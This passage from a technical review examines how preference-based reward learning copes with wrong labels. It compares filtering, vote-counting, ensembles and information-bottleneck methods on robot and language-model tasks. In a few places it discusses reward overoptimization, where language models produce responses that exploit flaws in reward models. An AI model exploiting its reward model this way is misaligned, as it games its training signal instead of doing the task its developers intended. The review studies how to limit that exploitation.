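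With 40% of the labels wrong, TREND succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks. Huang and colleagues report the effect of each part separately only for Button Press. On that task, PEBBLE failed completely, selection by the three models alone reached about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised success to about 90%. PEBBLE and RIME trailed TREND by nearly 40 points when given the same demonstration, which suggests that they reached roughly 50%. The selection and the demonstration thus seem to contribute about equally on this task. On the drawer task and Hammer, TREND led methods given the same demonstrations by 60 and 70 points, so the demonstrations cannot account for most of its success there.

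On Hammer, Huang and colleagues also trained each reward model on its own selection. This did better than PEBBLE but worse than exchanging selections between models, in line with the results on images.

They then replaced the simulated teacher with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model that can interpret images. Its labels for the drawer task had an error rate of 36.4%, and these errors came from the model rather than from random flips. An agent trained on these labels without a filter succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with one demonstration, while TREND reached about 90%. On Hammer and Button Press, up to half the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

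Researchers have also applied selection and correction to language models. Pan and colleagues compared co-teaching with other methods on noisy ratings of responses. *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrects labels during direct preference optimization and has a separate category for ties. RIME has no such category and can only keep, drop or reverse a label. None of these is right if the responses are equally good but the annotator preferred one.

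### Voting on reward functions

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rules out reward functions, whereas RIME and TREND select which labels to use. If a label favours segment A over segment B, any reward function that gives B the higher total contradicts it. One can start with every reward function the network can represent and remove those that contradict a label. When all labels are correct, the number of labels needed grows only slowly with the accuracy wanted. But a single wrong label permanently removes the true reward function.

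To prevent this, Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting collects labels in batches, usually of ten, and gives each reward function one vote for every label it agrees with. If the experimenter allows for two wrong labels in a batch of ten, a reward function needs at least eight votes to stay. The true reward function agrees with every correct label, so it stays as long as no batch contains more than two wrong ones.

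Some wrong reward functions also remain. Suppose a batch contains two wrong labels. The true reward function gets eight votes, but one that shares one of these mistakes and is otherwise correct gets nine. It remains until a later batch includes enough pairs that expose the mistake. Tolerating errors therefore requires more labels. In the Walker experiments, Xie and colleagues used 800 labels when all were correct and 1,200 when 20% were wrong.

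A program cannot check every possible neural network, so the method trains 16 of them to pass the vote in every batch so far. Training needs a gradient, which a simple count of votes does not have, so the method uses a smooth approximation during training. It then applies the exact count and replaces the networks that fail with slightly altered copies of the rest. It looks for new pairs that divide the 16 networks, with at least five on each side.

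Counting votes limits the influence of any one label. Under the cross-entropy loss, a wrong label has more influence the more confidently the model contradicts it, whereas in a vote count it changes the total by only one vote, however strong the contradiction. Once a network has its eight votes, fitting the remaining two labels also improves the objective very little, so the network is less likely to memorise them.

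Xie and colleagues compared the method with three reward models fitted with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The scores are ground-truth rewards averaged over five runs, and the last column gives the score of a planner that uses the true reward.

| Task | Method | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Bradley-Terry | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 | 149 |
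| Balancing a pole on a cart | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 | 149 |
| Walker | Bradley-Terry | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 | 473 |
| Walker | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 | 473 |
| Humanoid standing up | Bradley-Terry | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 | 210 |
| Humanoid standing up | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 | 210 |

With 30% of the labels wrong, batch cutting still reached 88% of the true reward's score on Walker, compared with 59% for the Bradley-Terry models. It also did better on three harder tasks: a robot hand turning a cube, a robot hand turning a toy bunny, and a four-legged robot standing on its hind legs.

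These scores aren't comparable with RIME's. Xie and colleagues used shorter episodes and a different reward for Walker, and they did not test RIME or TREND. They also used a planner instead of training a policy. At each step, the planner simulates hundreds of possible action sequences and chooses actions according to the current reward models. Wrong labels can still affect which clips the annotator sees, but no Q-function or policy carries forward the effects of an earlier reward model.

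The experiments also add errors in a way that favours the method. Xie and colleagues flipped a random selection of labels within each batch and set the tolerance to the true error rate. Real errors would be spread less evenly across batches. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches of ten will contain more than two errors, and each of those batches can eliminate the true reward function. Raising the tolerance to three errors lowers the figure to 12%. In a test on Walker with 20% errors, this higher tolerance did little harm, while a tolerance of zero reduced performance sharply, so overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it.

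## Errors that depend on what is compared

Most tests of RIME, TREND and batch cutting used uniform noise, although people make more mistakes on close pairs. Li and colleagues tested whether a filter built for uniform noise works when errors cluster on certain pairs.

### A flip probability for each pair

Li and colleagues replace the single error rate ε in the earlier formula for slips with a function N(A, B), the probability that the annotator reverses the correct label for segments A and B. Each pair therefore has its own error rate. The noise is uniform if N is constant and feature-dependent otherwise. They tried several feature-dependent versions of N.

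- **Similarity noise** strikes pairs of similar clips. One version sets N to 1/d², capped at 1, where d is the distance between the clips when each is written out as a list of numbers (1,150 of them for a Cheetah clip). Another first compresses each clip with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reduce its input to a short code and rebuild it, and measures the distance between the codes.
- **Magnitude noise** strikes pairs that differ greatly in one physical quantity. For the walking and running robots this is the torque at the joints, because strong torques can make a robot look unstable. For the robot arm it is how far the gripper moves.
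- **Margin noise** strikes the pairs whose predicted margin is closest to zero. The program ranks the pairs by margin and reverses the labels at the uncertain end until it reaches the chosen error rate.
- **Hybrid noise** ranks pairs by a weighted sum of the margin score and one of the other scores.
- **Adversarial noise** uses the correct labels to find the pairs on which RIME's filter would most readily accept a wrong one.

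The printed formula for magnitude noise can't be the rule used in the experiments. If it gives N for a pair of clips in one order, it gives 1 − N in the other, so with clips in random order it would reverse half of all labels regardless of the torques. The description of the experiments, in which labels flip when the torques differ a lot, makes more sense.

Margin noise causes more errors than confusion over the same pairs. An annotator who can't tell two clips apart will still pick the better clip half the time, so guessing on 40% of pairs produces an error rate of 20%. With margin noise, all of those pairs are mislabeled, so the error rate is 40%.

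### Which errors a filter can see

RIME accepts or rejects a label based on its loss, which depends only on the predicted margin. On Walker with 30% uniform errors, its threshold settled at 0.97. If the model favours the better segment by 4, a wrong label has a loss of 4.02 and RIME rejects it. If the model favours the better segment by only 0.3, the wrong label has a loss of 0.85 and the correct one 0.55, so RIME would accept either. After training on a few such wrong labels, the model may favour the worse segment, making RIME more likely to reject correct labels for similar pairs.

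A threshold below 0.69 would catch the wrong label in this example, but only by rejecting every label that does not match the model's current prediction.

More labels would not help. Averaging many labels corrects for uniform noise because most labels are correct on every kind of pair, but with 40% margin noise, the labels are correct only where the model is already fairly confident.

Labeling errors on nearly identical clips should matter less. The gradient of the loss for one label is proportional to the difference between the gradients of the two clips' predicted rewards with respect to the network's weights. For nearly identical clips, those two gradients almost cancel, so the label hardly changes the network whether it is right or wrong. An agent that ranks two almost identical strides in the wrong order also usually loses very little reward.

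This argument doesn't extend to clips that merely have similar predicted rewards. A slow, steady walk and a sprint that ends in a fall may have the same predicted total, but they consist of very different states, so the errors in their predicted rewards don't cancel. Early in training, almost all of the model's predictions are uncertain, and margin noise can reverse labels for pairs that anyone would find easy to compare.

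### RIME with patterned errors

Li and colleagues ran RIME on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped at error rates from 10% to 40%, with five runs per setting. The label budget was 1,000 for Walker and Cheetah and 4,000 for Quadruped. The table gives the final returns on all three tasks at 30%, and on Cheetah at 40%, where the differences were largest.

| Errors | Walker, 30% | Quadruped, 30% | Cheetah, 30% | Cheetah, 40% |
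|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 ± 177 | 313 ± 194 | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 |
| Similarity (distance) | 517 ± 228 | 214 ± 135 | 381 ± 106 | 270 ± 161 |
| Similarity (autoencoder) | 663 ± 173 | 230 ± 152 | 369 ± 163 | 212 ± 107 |
| Magnitude | 625 ± 94 | 216 ± 70 | 440 ± 86 | 114 ± 68 |
| Margin | 498 ± 130 | 195 ± 118 | 182 ± 114 | 2 ± 5 |
| Margin and distance | 369 ± 169 | 156 ± 129 | 295 ± 132 | 0.04 ± 0.08 |
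| Margin and autoencoder | 267 ± 144 | 150 ± 57 | 433 ± 181 | 251 ± 150 |
| Margin and magnitude | 338 ± 201 | 130 ± 67 | 403 ± 50 | 79 ± 73 |
| Adversarial | 550 ± 157 | 85 ± 34 | 408 ± 139 | 26 ± 36 |

On Cheetah at 40% noise, margin noise cuts the return from 309 to 2. This drop is more than six standard errors, far too large to be chance. Distance noise alone leaves a return of 270, which fits the argument that errors on nearly identical clips do little harm, but mixing it with margin noise brings the return down to about zero.

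On Walker, the agent did better under margin noise (498) than under uniform noise (363), which seems to show the opposite, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. The uniform result is also suspiciously low, because Cheng and colleagues reported a return of 741 for RIME on Walker with the same error rate and number of labels. Compared with 741, the return of 498 would make margin noise look harmful here too.

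The low baseline matters because every comparison on a task at a given error rate uses the same five uniform runs, so one lucky or unlucky set of runs shifts eight comparisons at once. In the published returns, patterned errors reduced performance more than uniform errors in 30 of 32 comparisons on Cheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but in only 11 of 32 on Walker. The shared runs make these counts weaker evidence than they look. The paper says that errors based on the autoencoder's codes hurt performance in most settings on every task, with Walker at 30% as an exception, but its figures show that performance on Walker was also better with these errors than with uniform errors at 10% and 20%.

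One of the three hybrids gave the lowest return in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and error rate. Li and colleagues tried several weights for the hybrid of margin and magnitude and reported a different "optimum" for nearly every setting. This appears to be the most damaging weight, which makes that hybrid look worse than it would with a fixed weight.

They repeated the experiment on three robot-arm tasks, Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer, without the autoencoder and without the hybrid of margin and magnitude. Leaving magnitude noise aside, patterned errors gave a lower return than uniform ones in 45 of 48 comparisons. On Button Press at 30%, the return was 2,782 with uniform noise, 865 with margin noise and 1,306 with distance noise. (These are returns, not success rates.)

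Distance noise harmed performance on these tasks. On Hammer, it cut the return from 4,058 to 1,378 at an error rate of only 10%. Perhaps this is because a centimetre can decide whether a robot arm succeeds or fails. A clip in which the hammer touches the nail and one in which it stops just short are close together as lists of numbers, but their rewards may differ a lot.

Magnitude noise was often easier to handle than uniform noise. On Button Press at 30% noise, for example, the return rose to 3,477. Li and colleagues suggest that RIME can learn to recognise a large difference in torque or movement as a sign of a wrong label. RIME does not test for these differences directly, but pairs that differ greatly in movement often differ in reward too, so wrong labels for them have high losses once the model has learned the task.

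### RIME against methods without a filter

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, none of which tries to detect wrong labels. They report that in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped, RIME was not consistently the best of the four. The final returns in their tables give lower figures. By that measure, RIME failed to come first in 26 of the 32 cases on Cheetah (81%), 16 of 32 on Walker (50%) and 9 of 32 on Quadruped (28%).

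We can learn little about filtering from these percentages. Four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, and RIME missed it less often than that on two of the three tasks. The percentages also include cases with uniform noise, where RIME missed first place in 6 of 12 (50%). It missed in 45 of the 84 cases with patterned errors (54%), so patterned errors barely changed how often it came first.

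PEBBLE is the more useful comparison because RIME is built on it. With patterned errors, RIME had a higher return than PEBBLE in 24 of 28 cases on Quadruped and 20 of 28 on Walker, but in only 10 of 28 on Cheetah. Cheetah was also the only task where RIME had no advantage over PEBBLE in the original tests with uniform noise.

The clearest evidence against RIME's filter comes from Cheetah at 40% noise. Under margin noise, PEBBLE kept a return of 188 while RIME's was 2, and under the hybrid of margin and distance noise, PEBBLE kept 280 while RIME's was almost zero. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the filter's effect. Margin noise puts errors where the learner's own reward model is unsure, so the two methods received different wrong labels. RIME also differs from PEBBLE in its warm start, which Li and colleagues did not test separately.

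Among the methods without a filter, RUNE was the most stable and SURF was often the worst. Li and colleagues suspect that SURF's automatic labelling is the cause. They left out TREND because its code was not public, so nobody knows whether exchanging labels between three models, as TREND does, would help. I expect it would help only where the models are unsure about different pairs.

### Vision-language models as annotators

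Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can label pairs far more cheaply than people can. Li and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. They prompted each model to describe two images and how they differ with respect to the goal, then to choose the image closer to the goal. They discarded pairs for which the model's output indicated uncertainty or no difference. For comparison, they trained agents on labels with uniform noise at each model's measured error rate.

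| Task | Model | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The smallest model got nearly half the labels wrong, yet the agent still learned to balance the pole reasonably well. Uniform noise at the same rate ruined training. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at almost the same angle.

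As a rough illustration, suppose the model labels pairs at random when the two options look alike and is always right otherwise. An error rate of 45.8% then means that it labels 91.6% of pairs at random, and the other 84 labels in every 1,000 are correct. If the same error rate applied uniformly to all pairs, 1,000 labels would be equivalent to only about 7 correct ones, by the (1 − 2ε)² rule.

The larger models do not fit this account. Both made few errors but did worse than uniform noise at the same error rate. Li and colleagues ran each larger model only once, so these differences may be due to chance. They also write that the smallest model led to faster learning than the larger ones, but its agent had the lowest final return of the three.

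In Soccer, a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. Learning this task failed with every teacher's labels, and it also failed with uniform noise at the same rates. Some of the teachers' errors were again on similar images. Others occurred because the model failed to detect the ball. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points to two more causes of such errors. Each image can show more progress on a different aspect of the task, as when the gripper is nearer the handle in one but the door is further open in the other. A 2D image from a fixed camera may also lack the information needed for the correct answer, in which case a better model would not help.

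### Where people make mistakes

There is little evidence on how human errors are distributed. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) labelled 60 pairs of 1.5-second clips at each of several gaps in reward, and their labels matched the ground-truth reward less often as the gap shrank. Later tests for CLARIFY showed the same pattern. In both cases the annotators were the researchers. The CLARIFY instructions also closely followed the terms of the reward function. For a Walker pair, the annotator had to judge stability first, then speed, then posture. These tests can show that small differences are hard to see, but they reveal little about people who don't know the task or have their own idea of good walking.

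For training, Mu and colleagues built a simulated teacher that labels at random when two clips come from episodes with nearly equal returns. Their error setting is the threshold for how close the returns must be, not the share of labels that are wrong. At a setting of 0.3, when the program chose pairs by ensemble disagreement, the teacher could tell apart only 24% to 36% of them on four locomotion tasks and guessed on the rest, so roughly 32% to 38% of all labels were wrong. Because the rule compares the returns of whole episodes, it can also randomise the label for two clips that plainly differ.

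People make some errors because they overlook details, and a better labelling tool can reduce these errors. *FARPLS* (2024) describes an interface that helps annotators notice fine differences between robot movements. In its study, 42 participants each labelled 105 pairs of pick-and-place movements. Those who used the interface were significantly more consistent than those who used an ordinary side-by-side display, though this does not show that their labels were more accurate. The interface users took longer but did not report a higher mental load.

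### Methods for patterned errors

If we know which pairs are likely to be mislabeled, the simplest remedy is to leave them out. Li and colleagues added this step to RIME and tested it on Walker with similarity noise. When they knew the error rate, they dropped that share of the pairs, starting with the most similar, and the agent consistently did better than with RIME alone. When they did not know the rate, they dropped the more similar half, which helped at error rates of 30% and 40%.

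Removing pairs works for similar clips because their labels carry little information anyway. It would work poorly for margin noise because it would remove the pairs the model could learn most from. It also requires knowing what kind of mistake the annotator makes, which Li and colleagues acknowledge is a strict assumption.

S-EPOA is designed to avoid hard pairs. Before any labelling, its agent learns a range of "skills", behaviours that differ visibly. S-EPOA then favours pairs whose skills have very different predicted returns and on which the reward ensemble disagrees. On Walker, this raised the share of pairs that the simulated teacher could tell apart from 24% to 46%, but on the two Quadruped tasks the share rose by only two or three percentage points.

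Mu and colleagues report that S-EPOA beat PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME on most tasks, but its agents had 500,000 to 1,000,000 steps of pre-training, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE. S-EPOA also uses SURF's cropping and automatic labelling, and without them it did about as poorly as the other methods. The experiments therefore don't show how much of its lead comes from choosing clearer pairs.

Another option is to replace doubtful automatic labels with more reliable ones. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) labels pairs automatically, using numerical codes for images and text, and sorts the labels with two thresholds like RIME's. Pairs whose labels have an intermediate loss go to a reliable annotator instead of being discarded. But if the reward model rates both options about equally, a wrong label has a loss of only about 0.7. The pair then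 reaches the annotator only if the lower threshold is below that, and the method deliberately starts with a lenient one. *SPEAR* (2026) also uses labels sparingly, choosing which pairs to send to a vision-language model that may decline to answer.

Reward shaping also limits the damage from label errors, but only for tasks that already have a reliable signal of success, such as a sensor that detects an open door. The program uses the labels to learn a score Φ for each state and pays the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. Over a long episode these bonuses cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. A bad Φ can therefore slow the agent down, but it can't change which policy is best.

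*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tests this on a door-opening task with a simulated teacher of fixed accuracy. When more than half the labels were wrong, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than agents given only the success signal, but they learned to open the door even when every label was wrong. The test did not vary which pairs were mislabeled, but the cancellation holds for any Φ, regardless of the pattern of errors that produced it.

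## Constraining and averaging reward models

Filtering requires deciding which labels are wrong, and mistakes can make the reward model worse. Researchers can avoid these decisions by building the reward model so that no single label has much effect on it.

Weight decay does this by adding a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the network's squared weights. Take the earlier example of 100 pairs that all illustrate one rule, ten of them mislabelled. Suppose the model's margin for each pair is a shared number plus a number specific to that pair, and the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of all their squares. The lowest total loss then gives these margins, where a positive margin favours the truly better segment:

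| λ | Correctly labelled pairs | Mislabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

With a weak penalty, the model memorises the ten wrong labels. At λ = 1 it doesn't fit them, because the shared number improves the fit on 90 labels, while each wrong label needs its own number. Like early stopping, weight decay can also prevent the model from fitting correct labels for unusual clips. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the strength of their penalty to keep the loss on held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

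On some tasks they also used dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step. If the network fits one odd label through a few units, it loses that fit whenever those units are off, but it keeps a pattern that is spread over many units.

Bounding the reward model's output is much less effective, because the usual limits of −1 and 1 per step are loose enough for the model to memorise a wrong label. A 10% error rate implies a maximum margin of 2.20 between two segments. For 50-step segments, enforcing that maximum would require a bound of ±0.022 per step, which would restrict the fitting of correct labels just as much.

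### What averaging removes

Averaging several reward models removes the errors on which they differ. If each model's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two models have correlation c, the average of N models has an error variance of

σ² × [c + (1 − c)/N]

Averaging three reward models with independent errors (c = 0) cuts the variance to a third of a single model's. With c = 0.5, averaging three models cuts it only to about two thirds, and adding more models can't bring it below half.

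Models trained on the same labels will have correlated errors. If all three of PEBBLE's reward models memorise the same labelling mistake, their average contains it too. Because the models start from different weights, they may generalise differently from that mistake to unlabelled clips. Averaging should therefore help more with new clips than with the mislabelled pair, and it can't remove a systematic bias in the labels, such as the Myopic teacher's.

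Giving the models different labels lowers the correlation. Christiano and colleagues trained each member of their ensemble on a random sample of the labels, drawn with replacement, so each label was missing from about 37% of the samples. (TREND's exchange of selected labels between models has a similar effect.) The drawback is that each model learns from fewer distinct labels.

### Ensembles of language-model rewards

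Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test with known label errors in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the ground truth, had it label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and reversed 25% of the labels. They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree at about that rate, though two annotators who each erred independently on 25% of pairs would disagree on 37.5%.

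They then trained five smaller reward models on identical labels, varying only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. They compared three ways of combining the predictions: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose four members give a bad response a reward of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a better response 1.5. The bad response averages 2, so it ranks above the better one under the first rule. The second rule uses its lowest reward, 1, so it ranks below. The third rule subtracts half the variance, which is 4, from the average. That leaves 0, so the bad response ranks below again.

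In the main experiment, a language model generated up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, and the one with the highest combined reward was selected. With noisy labels, the true reward under plain averaging eventually fell as the number of responses grew, because a larger pool contains more responses that at least one reward model badly overrates. It did not fall under the two cautious rules. All three rules beat single reward models, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with error-free ones.

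When Coste and colleagues trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, the cautious rules reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

Much of the damage from random label errors therefore seems to differ between models trained on the same labels. However, the errors in this test were uniform, which is the easiest kind for an ensemble to handle.

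Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human labels and found errors that no way of combining reward models removed. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each pretrained model into five reward models, making 25 at each size. These 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both the summarization and the dialogue task.

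Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. Even so, language models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these outputs too highly.

Preference comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, so the lowest of five models' rewards means little if each model has its own zero. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero.

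Label errors may strengthen such shared habits. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but its margins shrank much faster. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the margins for DeBERTa, a small language model, and swapping 33% halved them for the larger Gemma-2-2B. This matches the earlier argument that uniform errors distort the sizes of gaps more than their signs.

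The correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with 50% of them swapped, though the two figures may be different kinds of correlation, so the size of the rise is uncertain. At 50% the labels are random, and the reward model can't learn a preference for long answers from them. The preference must come from chance or from the network it was initialized from. If it comes from the network, every ensemble member initialized from that network would share it.

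This is also a concern for ensembles that use less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several, including one that gives a single network many output layers and another that trains a small set of extra weights for each member. The second kind resisted exploitation better in a direct comparison, possibly because its members can differ more.

### A penalty on information

*Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) adds both a constraint and an ensemble of reward models to PEBBLE.

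1. An encoder network takes a state s and an action a and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a short list of numbers, the code z. One part of the encoder gives the mean μ(s, a) and another the covariance matrix Σ(s, a).
2. The program draws a code at random from that Gaussian.
3. A second network, the decoder, turns the code into a reward.
4. A penalty pulls every such Gaussian towards one fixed standard Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each direction.

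The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the fixed Gaussian, averaged over states and actions, and the full loss is

loss = φ × average KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy loss

For a code consisting of a single number, the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If the encoder gives every input that same distribution, the code contains no information about the input, so the decoder's output cannot depend on the input.

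The penalty grows as the code reveals more about the step. If the encoder gives good steps a mean of +2 and bad steps a mean of −2, both with σ = 1, a sampled code falls on the correct side of zero 98% of the time, and the penalty is 2. With means of ±0.1, the penalty drops to 0.005, but the code falls on the correct side only 54% of the time.

The general result follows from splitting the average penalty into two parts:

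average KL = I(Z; X) + KL(p(z) ‖ N(0, I))

Here X is the input, p(z) is the distribution of codes over all inputs, and I(Z; X) is the mutual information, which measures how much a code reveals on average about its input. The second part can't be negative, so the penalty is at least as large as the mutual information, and reducing the penalty limits how much the code can reveal.

A model with an information bottleneck penalty can still memorise wrong labels. Even if its code distinguishes only good steps from bad ones, and so reveals very little, the encoder can give the steps of one mislabelled clip the code for "good". The penalty is no larger than if those steps were coded correctly. Weight decay penalises such an exception because it needs weights of its own, whereas the bottleneck penalises what the code reveals, however complicated the encoder is. However, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018),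 in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, cite evidence that networks with this kind of penalty memorise random labels less.

### One hundred annotators

Xue and colleagues generated 100 simulated annotators for each task, using B-Pref's settings. Each annotator had a rationality constant β of 1, 5 or infinity, a short-sightedness factor γ between 0.8 and 1, a slip rate between 0% and 20%, and a small threshold for ties. The program picked one annotator at random for each pair.

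When the teacher made errors, PEBBLE's return on Walker fell from about 1,000 to roughly half that, and it learned no workable policy on Quadruped. With the new reward model, returns on Walker and Quadruped came close to those with error-free labels, and the return on Cheetah fell only slightly short. Performance recovered almost fully on Button Press and Hammer, but only partly on Sweep Into.

Strengthening the penalty improved performance on all six tasks. On Cheetah, raising φ from 1 to 10 to 100 increased the return from about 200 to 400 to nearly 600. Xue and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since such penalties normally get a small weight so that they don't overwhelm the labels.

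They attribute the gain partly to a narrower range of rewards, which ran from −0.6 to 0.15 at φ = 1 and from −0.5 to 0 at φ = 100. This is a weak explanation, because shrinking all rewards by the same factor doesn't change which policy is best. They also observed that only really good steps received high rewards at φ = 100, which changes the ranking and could matter more.

On Cheetah they also varied the number of annotators. The method clearly outperformed PEBBLE with ten annotators, and by a larger margin with 100. With a single annotator, both methods fell short of the error-free result and the new reward model gained little. One would expect this if the constraint mainly suppresses errors without a pattern, because one short-sighted annotator makes mistakes that follow a pattern, while a hundred annotators with different degrees of short-sightedness contradict one another on many pairs.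 The comparison may also reflect luck, since a lone annotator's settings are drawn at random only once.

The 100 "diverse" annotators in this experiment all judge by the same ground-truth reward and differ only in how accurately they follow it, so none of them prefers a steady gait to a fast one. Averaging is the right response to errors around a shared reward, but people who want different things may need separate reward models. Xue and colleagues describe that problem as a separate line of work.

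The method also appears to need many labels, roughly 100 times as many as RIME used, according to Cheng and colleagues. RIME's smallest budget for Walker was 500 labels, so this would mean about 50,000. They didn't run the method, so there is no comparison of the two on equal budgets.

If that estimate is right, PEBBLE's collapse is odd. The 100 annotators accidentally mislabeled 10% of pairs on average, but in the RIME experiments PEBBLE still achieved a return of 749 on Walker with 10% accidental errors and only 500 labels. Short-sightedness alone also did little damage, as PEBBLE scored 763 under the Myopic teacher. Perhaps the errors do more harm in combination, or a difference between the two implementations makes the new method's advantage look larger.

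### Does distance mean confidence?

Xue and colleagues use the same divergence to combine the ensemble. If KLᵢ is the divergence of model i's code from the fixed Gaussian for a given state and action, that model's reward gets the weight

Gᵢ = exp(KLᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(KLⱼ)

The reasoning is that a model that knows nothing about an input will output the fixed Gaussian, so a large distance from it shows confidence. On Walker, a single reward model did clearly worse than the ensemble. Plain averaging made training fluctuate severely, while weighted averaging kept it stable.

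The size of that difference is hard to reconcile with the loss. A model that ignores its input has a penalty of 0 and a cross-entropy loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A fully trained model must do at least as well, so at φ = 100 its average divergence on the training data can't exceed 0.0069. For three models with divergences of 0.005, 0.007 and 0.009, the weights are 33.3%, 33.3% and 33.4%, so the result is practically a plain average.

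The weights can differ much only on inputs with unusually large divergences, which are probably unlike anything the annotators labelled. If the three divergences for an unfamiliar state are 0, 1 and 3, the printed formula gives the third model 84% of the weight, though the code behind the experiments may scale the penalty differently. If the third model overrates the state, the ensemble will too. Coste and colleagues' cautious rules would instead lower the reward wherever the models disagree.

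Other work with similar encoders treats a large distance as a warning. Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of clothing and then mixed in handwritten digits. The distance, measured as a divergence, was larger for a random digit than for a random piece of clothing 93% of the time. It also helped identify misclassified clothing, though less well than the prediction's uncertainty did. Some unusual items had a large divergence but were classified confidently and correctly, so a large distance does not always mean an error.

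In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) apply such an encoder to language-model rewards. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses that exploited flaws in the reward model had codes far from those of ordinary responses. They therefore subtract a penalty for this distance during training.

These two studies measure distance from the codes of typical data. Xue and colleagues instead measure it from a fixed Gaussian that contains no data, so even a well-understood input can be far from it. Their weighting rule depends on the model with the largest divergence usually being the most accurate, but their experiments don't test whether it is.

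### Rewarding similarity to preferred behaviour

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (SARA; Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) limits the effect of single labels by discarding the pairings. It puts every segment that won its comparison in one group, every segment that lost in another, and tied segments in both.

1. One network turns each segment into a vector.
2. The program randomly splits each group into two subsets, with a new split on every pass through the data.
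3. A second network combines the vectors in each subset into one, giving two vectors for preferred behaviour, p₁ and p₂, and two for the rest, n₁ and n₂.
4. Training pulls p₁ and p₂ together and pushes them away from n₁ and n₂. The loss for p₁ is

   −ln [ e^(cos(p₁, p₂)/τ) / (e^(cos(p₁, p₂)/τ) + e^(cos(p₁, n₁)/τ) + e^(cos(p₁, n₂)/τ)) ]

   where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and τ is a constant. The other three vectors have matching losses.
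5. After training, the networks combine the whole preferred group into a single vector p*. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between p* and the vector for the agent's behaviour up to that step.

A reversed label puts two segments in the wrong groups, where correctly labeled segments outnumber them. Even if annotators compare random pairs without error, a quarter of the winners are worse than the median segment, because both segments fall below the median in a quarter of pairs. Reversing 20% of the labels raises that share to 35%, and reversing 40% raises it to 45%, which leaves little difference between the two groups. So one would expect SARA to tolerate moderate noise well but deteriorate at higher levels.

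Rajaram and colleagues tested this offline on six sets of recorded behaviour, two each for a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a robot arm in a kitchen. Each had 100 to 500 labelled pairs. They reversed 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the existing labels, which came from people, so even the 0% condition contained some errors. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, the same model with adaptive denoising training (which drops the labels with the highest losses), and DPPO, which learns a policy without a reward model. These are the average scores over the six datasets, with eight runs per dataset:

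| Labels reversed | Preference Transformer | With denoising | DPPO | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77 | 75 | 70 | 78 |
| 10% | 77 | 74 | 68 | 78 |
| 20% | 67 | 71 | 55 | 78 |
| 40% | 61 | 64 | 52 | 71 |

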